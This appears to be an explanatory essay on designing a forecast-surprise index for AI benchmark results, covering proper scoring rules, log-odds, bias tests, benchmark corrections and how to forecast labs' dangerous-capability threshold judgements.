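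Forecasts are easy to freeze when the date is known. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) stopped taking forecasts on 3 November, before the contest announced its winners. Labs rarely give forecasters a comparable date for model releases.

The panel could keep a standing forecast for each lab's next flagship model. The organisers would save a copy every week and use the last one saved at least seven days before the lab published any of the model's scores. The gap would limit the influence of leaks. Because the cutoff depends on the first published score rather than the release date, forecasts for o3 would have had to freeze before its announcement in December 2024, although the model came out months later.

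The panel also needs to say how its forecast depends on the release date, since people expect more from a later model. Suppose its median forecast for Tern's score is 72% for a release on 1 March and 78% for one on 1 June. If Tern comes out in mid-April, interpolating gives a consensus of about 75%, so a score of 78% is a surprise of about +3 points. The same score would have been a surprise of +6 points on 1 March and zero on 1 June. If Tern is never released, the question is void.

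Panel members should not see each other's answers before the freeze. When Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI systems, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems could not copy them.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that Tern will score above 75%, and the organisers award points equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she reports 100%, she can expect 0.70 points, so she expects a higher score if she exaggerates.

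Scoring her by the logarithm of that probability removes the incentive. Her expected score is then −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she reports 90%. If she reports 100%, she risks an infinite penalty.

For percentiles, a suitable rule is the pinball loss. If a forecaster gives q as the percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th) and the result is y, the penalty is:

τ × (y − q) if the result is above q

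(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the result is below q

Suppose her 90th percentile for Tern is 80%. If Tern scores 78%, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If it scores 84%, the penalty is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Setting the percentile too low risks an occasional large penalty, while setting it too high brings a small one nearly every time. Her expected penalty is lowest if she gives the score she really thinks Tern has a 90% chance of staying below. The organisers would add up the penalties for all five percentiles.

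Prizes that go only to the top few places can remove the incentive to forecast honestly, because someone in the middle of the ranking may gain more from an extreme guess. Paying everyone according to their score avoids this problem. The person who resolves the questions should not compete for the money. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, who resolved the questions for the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard.

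### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose a panel expects a model to score 50% on one benchmark and 88% on another, and it scores 60% and 98%. Both surprises are ten percentage points, but the model fails four-fifths as many tasks as expected on the first benchmark and only one-sixth as many on the second.

The log-odds scale separates them. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

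L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The surprise is the log-odds of the result minus the log-odds of the forecast. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has +1.99 and 12% has −1.99. If the forecast is 50% and the result is 60%, the surprise is +0.41. If the forecast is 88% and the result is 98%, it is +1.90.

The log-odds scale also fits Todd's observation that a jump from 2% to 4% is more like a jump from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. On that scale, the three jumps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

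A statistical argument also supports using log-odds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* applies a Rasch model, which gives every AI system an ability and every task a difficulty. The log-odds that a system solves a task are its ability minus the task's difficulty, so a gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task. The lab fitted the model to four-fifths of about 67,000 results. On the rest, the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time.

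This shows that the model is good at ranking likely and unlikely successes, but not that the intervals on its scale are exactly equal. Scores also rise less for the same gain in ability when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks, so surprises on different benchmarks still need standardising.

Near the top of the scale, a single task can change the log-odds substantially. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That version has 41 private problems, so 88% means 36 solved. One more correct answer would have raised the log-odds by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a model that had solved about half. At 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the solved and failed counts before calculating.

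Log-odds only suit scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. The organisers could count doublings for METR's time horizon and use plain differences for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 represents a strong human solution and higher scores are possible.

### Three ways to standardise

Economists standardise by the size of past surprises. For an AI benchmark, the formula would be:

z = (L(result) − L(forecast)) ÷ σ

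Here σ is the typical past error on that benchmark, for forecasts made about equally far ahead. Five past releases give only a rough estimate of σ. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Twenty releases would narrow this to between 0.8 and 1.5 times. But models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index come out seven or eight weeks apart, so collecting twenty would take nearly three years, and many benchmarks don't last that long. Pooling errors from several benchmarks would help, and is reasonable on the log-odds scale.

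Another option is to divide the forecast error by the disagreement among forecasters, which is known as soon as they answer. However, forecasters can agree and all be wrong. The three early forecasts of METR's 2026 time horizon ranged only from 20 to 24 hours, and the result was about 40 hours. Because the forecasts were so close together, the result was 6.6 standard deviations above the middle one on a scale of doublings, which would make it almost impossible by this measure.

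Cotra's own range gives a more sensible answer, because the result fell at about her 80th percentile. This suggests using the result's position in the forecast distribution. The organisers look up the percentile at which the result falls and convert it to the matching value of a standard normal distribution:

z = Φ⁻¹(percentile)

The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 80th becomes +0.84 and the 97.5th becomes +1.96. This method needs no history, works on any scale, and allows for forecasters who see more room for error in one direction than the other. However, it assumes that forecasters are well calibrated, so ordinary results will look extreme if a panel's ranges are too narrow. The 2025 respondents were reasonably well calibrated, since between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the benchmark results.

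A new index should probably start with each result's position in the forecast distribution. Once it has about twenty results, the organisers can check whether the standardised surprises have a typical size of 1. If the typical size is 1.5, they can divide all the surprises by 1.5.

The index is then the weighted average:

Index = Σ wᵢ × zᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Citi takes its weights from market reactions, which don't exist for benchmark scores. The simplest alternative is to give each subject, such as coding or mathematics, the same total weight, so that three coding tests don't count three times as much as one mathematics test. The results would still be correlated, because a stronger model tends to do better on everything. The organisers should also state how many scores each reading includes, because labs may not publish all of them.

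### A worked example from 2025

The AI Digest survey has the figures needed to illustrate the calculation. Its forecasts were for the end of the year, not for a particular release, so the example doesn't show what value a real index would have had.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Surprise in points | Log-odds of forecast | Log-odds of result | Log-odds surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
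| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | +1.99 | +1.44 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 | +0.49 | +1.52 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.41 | +0.97 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | −0.41 | −0.38 | +0.03 |
| Mean | | | +6.6 | | | +0.27 |

The mean of +0.27 implies that the odds of solving a task were about 31% higher than forecast. On a benchmark with a forecast score of 50%, that would mean an actual score of about 57%.

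Switching from percentage points to log-odds matters most for SWE-bench Verified. In percentage points, its shortfall was just over half the size of the surprise on OSWorld. In log-odds, the two nearly cancel out, because a seven-point difference is larger on that scale at 88% than at 60%.

Four results are too few to show that forecasters were too cautious overall. The surprises vary so much that the standard error of the mean is 0.34, larger than the mean.

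Standardising the surprises properly would require the spread of the forecasts for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained each result is a rough substitute. By that measure, Cybench stands out, because 30% of intervals missed the result, compared with 13% on SWE-bench Verified. As a stopgap, dividing all four surprises by their typical size of 0.65 gives −0.85, +1.58, +0.88 and +0.04, with a mean of +0.42. This puts them on a more familiar scale but adds no information about which miss was the most unusual.

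A surprise index for model releases would use one model's scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 40.3% on FrontierMath. Against the same forecasts, the surprises would have been −0.61 and +0.01.

### Corrections and retirements

Published results keep changing after a model's release. When Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, the log-odds surprise on that benchmark rose from +0.27 to +0.57, and the mean across all four benchmarks rose from +0.19 to +0.27. The organisers could publish one index using the first figures and another using the corrected figures, as statistical agencies do with revised data.

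RE-Bench is harder to correct because respondents forecast an average over seven tasks, but the score used to resolve the question covers only five. The estimated maximum scores on the tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the highest possible average on the other five is between 1.54 and 2.03. A score of 1.13 on five tasks is therefore not quite the quantity people forecast, even though it is very close to their median of 1.1.

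The largest correction so far was to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* once put the known errors at 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, leaving 338 of the original 350.

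Models rank about the same on the corrected version, but they all score higher. This affects some of the forecasts for 2026, because Cotra's January forecast of about 80% was for the old version, while the 94% that Todd reports for September presumably comes from the new one. If so, part of what looks like unexpected progress comes from correcting faulty problems. The 2025 forecast and result both used the old version, so the organisers should leave that surprise as it is.

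Questions that were still open in June 2026 had no such protection. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* had 143 forecasters and covered four measures up to September. Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4, probably because of the new version, and kept the other three. Annulling wastes forecasters' work, but it is better than comparing a forecast for one test with a score on another.

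*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned.

Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that codes well but has never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The median forecast for 2025 was 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the benchmark. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. Some of the 87% may therefore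 come from memory too, and the −0.55 surprise on SWE-bench Verified may reflect a limit of the test more than slow progress in coding.

It seems safer to drop a benchmark once the best scores come close to any plausible limit than to build such a limit into the formula. The organisers could use ln(p ÷ (c − p)), where c is the highest score that a model can fairly reach, but this is undefined when a forecast is above c, which is a case where the adjustment is needed. For example, a forecast of 88% has no log-odds when c is 84%. Estimates of c can also be badly wrong, as FrontierMath's error rate shows.

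A replacement benchmark may not last either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By that estimate, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. This is possible because not all broken tasks are too hard, and some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

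Benchmarks can also change without a new name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 problems. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made major changes to the software around the models, so its scores from before and after then are not directly comparable.

### Joining one version to the next

When a benchmark changes, the organisers would like to keep its history of forecast errors. They can do this if enough models have taken both versions. They plot each model's new score against its old one and fit a line:

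new score = α + β × old score

If β is 1, scores on the new version differ from scores on the old one by a constant, and typical forecast errors are the same size on both. If β is 1.2, gaps between models and typical forecast errors are both 20% larger on the new version.

Costa tested this on two pairs. Seven models had time horizons on both the original METR suite and the larger one from January 2026. With horizons measured in doublings, β was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who usually missed by half a doubling on the old suite should therefore expect to miss by about 0.6 of a doubling on the new one.

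The other pair was MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with six models in common. β was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds, which is close to a constant shift. This adds a little support for using log-odds, but the log-odds interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro has different questions with more answer options, so it may not measure quite the same ability.

With so few models, either comparison could reliably detect a difference from β = 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models, if their scores were as noisy and as widely spread as those in the two comparisons. Fewer might be enough if the organisers chose models from across the whole range of scores. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because anyone can still download and run them after labs have withdrawn their older closed models.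 Until enough models have been tested on both versions, the organisers can treat the new version as a new test and standardise its surprises by their position in the forecast distribution.

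## When does a run of surprises show that forecasters are biased?

Forecast bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. A run of positive surprises may indicate bias, but it can also come from luck or from one unusually good model whose scores are each counted as a separate surprise. Economists have tests that help distinguish these causes, but the tests require more independent surprises than AI forecasting has produced so far.

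### Bias, inaccuracy, overconfidence and luck

Suppose Panel A's surprises on four releases are +3, +4, +3 and +4 points. Its forecasts look biased because they are always too low, though never by more than four points. Panel B's surprises are −9, +10, −8 and +7. They average zero, so Panel B shows no sign of bias, although it is much less accurate. If Panel B was also 80% sure each time that its forecast was within two points of the result, it was overconfident, since all four forecasts missed by more than that.

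Results can beat the median forecast several times in a row by chance, even if the forecasters are unbiased. Each result has a 50% chance of beating an unbiased panel's median, so six independent results will all beat it one time in 64. Across ten such panels, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 15%. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, four of the five benchmark results beat the median forecast. With an unbiased panel and independent results, at least four of five would do so 19% of the time, so that count alone is weak evidence of bias.

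### Four tests

The simplest test divides the mean surprise by its standard error:

t = mean surprise ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the surprises and n is their number. With a few dozen independent surprises, a t beyond about ±2 is hard to attribute to chance. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, ran a version of this test that allows for correlated errors. Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasters overestimated the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills a year ahead by an average of 0.70 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.19, so t was −3.7. The Congressional Budget Office's four-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth were too high by a similar amount, 0.62 points, but the standard error was 0.53, so the overestimate could easily have been due to chance.

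Another test, which Prieto applied to Metaculus's AI tournament, checks whether results fall evenly across the forecast percentiles. Too many results in the upper half suggest underestimation, while too many at both ends suggest overconfidence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of results below any percentile and the expected share. With the tournament's 69 results, the gap must be about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 results it must be about 29 points, so a new index could pass this test with quite poor forecasts.

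The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression tests whether results rise one for one with forecasts:

result = α + β × forecast + error

An unbiased and efficient panel should have α = 0 and β = 1. If the slope β is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high relative to low ones, even if the average surprise is zero. Farmer and colleagues found a slope of 0.94 for one-year forecasts of GDP growth but only 0.03 for three-year forecasts, which were therefore almost no help in predicting which years would have high growth. For the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 AI survey, measured in log-odds, the slope is 0.65, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.4, which is too wide to show whether the true slope differs from 1. A slope other than 1 is also harder to interpret when the forecasts are averages, because a consensus can fail this test even when each member uses partial information efficiently,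 as *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, notes.

The fourth test, the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression, detects slow updating. It asks whether surprises follow from the panel's latest change of mind:

surprise = α + β × (latest forecast − earlier forecast) + error

Suppose a panel raises its forecast for Tern from 66% to 72% after a rival's strong release. If β is 0.5 and α is zero, Tern will on average score three points above the new forecast, so the panel should have raised its forecast by nine points instead of six. A negative β would mean that the panel tends to revise its forecasts too much. For Treasury bill rates three quarters ahead, Farmer and colleagues estimated β at 0.62, which implies that forecasters revised their forecasts by about three-fifths as much as they should have.

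This test needs two forecasts of the same score, which a panel that saves its forecasts weekly would have. Both must assume the same release date, since a panel may raise its forecast only because a release has slipped. A related test by the economist William Nordhaus checks whether one revision predicts the next. It needs no results, so organisers could run it before a model comes out. A panel that raises its forecast for Tern week after week is probably reacting too slowly to new information.

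Running all four tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, an unbiased panel would fail at least one about 19% of the time. Organisers should therefore choose the main test before they see the results. The mean of the standardised surprises is the natural choice, since the index also reports it.

### Why ten scores count as fewer than two

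Because a stronger model tends to beat expectations on many tests at once, ten surprises from Tern contain less information than one surprise from each of ten separate releases. When every pair of surprises has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of independent surprises is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten benchmarks correlated at 0.6 provide the equivalent of 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent surprises. A hundred benchmarks would raise this only to 1.7, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. By the same calculation, the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey provide about 1.5.

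The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption. Epoch AI reports that performance on OSWorld and FrontierMath is quite correlated with performance on the survey's three coding-related benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. But surprises may be less correlated than scores, since scores all rise over time and forecasters already allow for that. Ten benchmarks would count as 2.7 independent ones if the correlation between surprises were 0.3, and as 1.2 if it were 0.8.

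The number of surprises needed to detect a bias depends on its size. For a bias of half a standard deviation, the calculation is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 32

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. At 1.6 independent surprises per release, 32 surprises take roughly 20 releases. An index with a single benchmark would need 32 releases, so adding nine benchmarks reduces the wait by only about 12 releases.

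This calculation assumes that surprises are roughly normally distributed with a known spread, that the bias stays constant, and that every release comes with all ten scores. Its most doubtful assumption is that surprises on different releases are independent. If a panel freezes its forecast for one model before it has seen the previous model's scores, the same unexpected advance can cause both surprises. If each release's average surprise has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, 0.09 with the one after that, and so on, the number of releases needed rises to about 37. At one record-setting model every seven or eight weeks, that would take more than five years.

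Large biases are much easier to find. Detecting a bias of one standard deviation takes only eight independent surprises, or about five releases. If an index shows no bias after ten releases, its forecasters probably don't have a very large one, but they could still have a moderate one.

### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took the leaders' claims about the next six months as claims about the next six to 18 months would have done well. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed were much too low.

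The pattern extends beyond benchmarks. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

This evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because the results come from the same 18 months and partly from the same models. Some of the forecasts were also for the end of 2026, so an October review can show that a forecast was too low, if AI has already passed it, but not that it was too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue may still turn out to be too high. Early scoring therefore favours the conclusion that people underestimated progress, though it can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where the 2025 score had already beaten his forecast for 2026.

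*AI 2027* appears to show the opposite error, since the AI Futures Project put actual progress at about 65% and later 75% of the scenario's pace. Part of that increase may reflect a change in method, because the project dropped old predictions from the August grading. These included its predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025, among them the overestimate for SWE-bench Verified.

The individual predictions missed in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, while the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion. The AI Futures Project calculated that progress on the time horizon for 80% success was at 104% of the scenario's pace when compared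 with a corrected model, but 66% when compared with its original graph, which contained an error.

Even a consistent 75% would not show that the forecasters were too optimistic, because the *AI 2027* scenario was faster than some of their median forecasts. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. The team's statistical model at the time gave December 2028, and Eli Lifland's median was 2030. Progress can therefore be slower than the scenario and still faster than Lifland expected. A surprise index would have used the medians rather than the scenario.

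The earlier tournaments and surveys also erred in both directions. The evidence suggests that broad panels underestimated benchmark scores and AI revenue in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't support a fixed correction for all forecasters or all kinds of AI progress.

### Testing the explanations

Outdated baselines explain part of two large misses. The median revenue forecast in the 2025 survey was 3.4 times the starting figure that respondents saw. Applying the same multiple to the later estimate of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. On Cybench, a government test had already found a score of 45%. If respondents had started from that score and expected the same gain in log-odds, they would have forecast 71% instead of 62%, which would also have removed about 40% of the surprise. Both calculations assume that people reasoned from the figure they saw.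 The survey's old baseline for SWE-bench Verified was also too low by some measures, but that forecast was too high.

Neglect of trends can explain only a small part of the Cybench miss, because the formula that extrapolated past scores came just four points closer than the survey. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who trusted straight lines on logarithmic charts predicted AI capabilities well but did worse on politics and culture, where there was no such line to extend. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

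Some technical questions have no established trend either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a forecaster who expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he had raised his estimate to about 20 times. He had underestimated how much AI systems gain from being able to write their own tests and keep correcting their work.

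The choice of benchmarks can produce positive surprises even when nobody is biased. Organisers prefer benchmarks with low scores because models have room to improve, and a record score can only rise. Suppose a benchmark's record is 7% and five results are equally likely: 8%, 10%, 13%, 25% and 50%. The correct median forecast is 13%, but the average result is 21.2%, so a perfect forecaster would have an average surprise of +8.2 points. Over many such forecasts, the mean test would eventually indicate bias where there is none, whereas a test based on percentiles would not. This is another reason to standardise surprises by their position in the forecast distribution. The 2025 survey is consistent with this explanation, since the benchmark with the highest starting score was the only one that fell short of its forecast, but five benchmarks are very little evidence.

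Questions about the best score of any model create a similar problem. Suppose five labs each release a model, and each model's score is drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of five points. The best of the five scores will average about 66%, so forecasters who answer 60% because they have one typical flagship model in mind will usually be too low. The effect is smaller in practice because labs use similar methods and their scores rise together. It also can't be the main explanation for every surprise. The SWE-bench Verified question asked for the best score, but the result was below the forecast, and the largest miss was on revenue, which is a total. An index could avoid the problem by using forecasts for one named model at a time.

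### When careful forecasters keep missing

The standard tests assume that a rational forecaster already knows how the world works and lacks only the latest data. Farmer and colleagues dropped this assumption and simulated forecasters who applied Bayes' rule correctly to US interest rates but had to learn how much of each movement was permanent. In 1951 the US had a long history of stable rates, so the simulated forecasters began by treating most movements as temporary. Rates then rose for decades before falling for decades. The simulated forecasters' errors showed the same patterns as real professionals' errors, including bias and slow updating.

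Learning was slow because quarterly movements contain little information about the long run. In simulations with a known true model, forecasters were still far from it after 70 years. Starting with no opinion would not have made their forecasts noticeably more accurate. The direction of the error depended on their starting beliefs, and those who began by expecting too much persistence overreacted instead.

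AI forecasters faced a similar problem in early 2025, when Todd was splitting the difference between the faster recent trend and the older one. For example, METR's time horizon would double 1.97 times in a year at its 2024 doubling time of 185 days, and 2.70 times at its 2025 doubling time of 135 days. A forecaster who gives the two rates equal weight expects 2.34 doublings. If the faster rate continues, her forecast for the first year will be 0.37 doublings too low.

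Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a faster and a slower growth rate. Each year's measured growth has a random error of half a doubling, but the measurements match the faster rate exactly. Bayes' rule raises her confidence in that rate from 50% to 74% after one year and 89% after two, so her next two forecasts are too low by 0.19 and 0.08 doublings. Her forecasts are too low three years in a row, even though her reasoning is correct. If growth had returned to the slower rate, they would have been too high just as often.

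The forecaster at Redwood Research revised his views in much the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, but he didn't treat that as much evidence by itself because some models are bound to be large improvements. Then Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. This, together with demonstrations of AI completing very large software projects, led him to raise his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

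A long run of surprises is therefore evidence that forecasts were too low, but not necessarily that forecasters ignored what they knew. The size of the misses helps show whether they did. A careful learner's misses should shrink while a new trend holds, so slow learning becomes a less convincing explanation if the misses stay the same size over many releases with no further change in the trend.

### Would correcting for past bias help?

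The obvious correction is to add the average past surprise to the next forecast. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether this would have helped economists, using only the data available when each forecast was made. They also tested a correction based on recent forecast revisions. These are the changes in total squared error for forecasts three quarters ahead:

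| Forecast | Correcting for average past error | Correcting for slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4% larger | 12% larger |
| Unemployment | 3% larger | 25% larger |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 42% larger | 2% larger |
| Federal funds rate | 6% smaller | 20% smaller |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 30% smaller | almost unchanged |

Most corrections made the economic forecasts worse because the errors didn't keep the same pattern. When the pandemic began, forecasters cut their estimates of economic activity. The correction for slow updating cut them further, just before activity recovered faster than expected. But past errors were a good guide to future ones for interest rates, which fell for decades while forecasters kept expecting them to be higher.

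Hindsight also makes biases look larger than they were. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, found that forecast revisions stopped being useful predictors of errors once the test used only information available at the time. They still improved on professional forecasts with a machine-learning system that combined the survey forecast with hundreds of other data series. Professionals had put too much weight on their own judgment and too little on public data. But the system failed to recognise the 2008 recession as it happened, and a new AI index would have far less data to learn from.

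AI benchmark scores could resemble interest rates if progress keeps outpacing expectations. But forecasters also notice their mistakes. Todd reports that he had corrected his two main errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Adding his average past surprise to them would correct the same errors twice. Corrections can also overshoot. Cotra revised her time-horizon forecast in March 2026, and the revised forecast now looks far too high.

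A partial correction would be safer. Suppose organisers think before seeing any data that a panel's bias is probably within half a standard deviation of zero, and treat that as the standard deviation of their prior belief. After five releases with 1.6 independent surprises each, they have eight. If the mean is +0.5, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of the bias of:

0.5 × 8 ÷ (8 + 4) = +0.33

The 4 is the variance of a single surprise (1) divided by the variance of the prior (0.25). Organisers could publish a second forecast, raised by 0.33 standard deviations, and see whether it predicts later results more accurately than the original. The index should keep using the panel's uncorrected consensus, because its purpose is to record what the panel expected.

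## Can the results of dangerous-capability evaluations be forecast in the same way?

The results can only partly be forecast in the same way. Some dangerous-capability evaluations produce a score, which forecasters can predict like any benchmark result. Others end in a judgement that a model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, and a few are trials with human volunteers. The short record so far includes large errors in both directions. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test, but they expected it to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did.

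### Scores, judgements and trials

The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, is close to an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates this test as much more informative than broader biology quizzes, partly because it covers practical know-how. But Anthropic points out that a quiz score alone doesn't show how much a model adds to biological risk.

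Labs therefore also define capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. For biological weapons, High roughly means that a model can substantially help a novice make a known weapon, and Critical roughly means that it can help an expert develop a new one. No single score decides whether a model has reached such a level. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that preliminary tests of a model called Astra in August 2026 showed so much progress that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anyone forecasting this in July would have had to predict the company's judgement as well as the model's abilities.

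Studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model improves people's performance, produce numbers that outsiders may not be able to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. This was below Anthropic's danger threshold of five times, but the company still said it couldn't rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that the control group scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so a forecaster would need to know whether the scale went above 100%. If it didn't, no model could have reached the threshold.

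Evaluators often withhold details of biological tests for security reasons, which makes forecasting even harder. Outsiders may see only a one-line conclusion and have no past scores to extrapolate from.

### The 2025 forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey for 2025 included four questions on the risk levels that OpenAI would report for its models before adding safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. These are the median probabilities and outcomes that Epoch AI gives:

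| Risk area | Level by end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |

Two of the questions resolved within months, when Deep Research reached Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini reached Medium for autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could resolve the question about persuasion.

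The new framework also tracked biological and chemical risk differently, so AI Digest expected in mid-2025 to declare the CBRN question ambiguous. Epoch AI's later review counts it as a Yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. Forecasters on Metaculus faced the same uncertainty. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) once showed a 40% chance from nine forecasters. A later copy shows 10% and no resolution, although the matching question on cybersecurity has resolved Yes. The 10% may reflect doubts about the resolution more than doubts about the models. To avoid this, organisers could save the framework's wording when the question opens and name a judge who will apply it even if the lab changes its rules.

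The 30% forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Under the old definition, a model reached High if it helped either an expert develop a novel threat or someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but meeting the second condition was enough. Asking for a separate probability for each condition would make this mistake less likely. Respondents may also have expected OpenAI to underreport such risks, though Epoch AI thinks this explains only a small part of the miss.

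### Scoring a yes-or-no surprise

To score a threshold question, the organisers can count Yes as 1 and No as 0, then subtract the forecast probability. For the CBRN question:

1 − 0.30 = +0.70

If no model had reached High, the surprise would have been −0.30. A positive surprise means models crossed a danger threshold that forecasters had not been sure they would cross.

The surprise can be standardised by dividing it by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p:

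z = (outcome − p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

For the CBRN question, this gives 0.70 ÷ 0.46 = +1.53. A No would have given −0.65. If the true probability is 30%, these values average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so they are on the same scale as standardised surprises from benchmarks.

The standardised surprises for cybersecurity and autonomy are +0.82 and +0.73, and the mean of all three is +1.03. This suggests that the forecast probabilities were too low, but three questions provide little evidence. If the three probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, all three would come out Yes about 12% of the time. If the risk levels tend to rise together, the chance could be as high as 30%.

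Organisers can reward individual forecasters using the Brier score, a proper scoring rule equal to the square of the surprise. Lower scores are better. On the CBRN question, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

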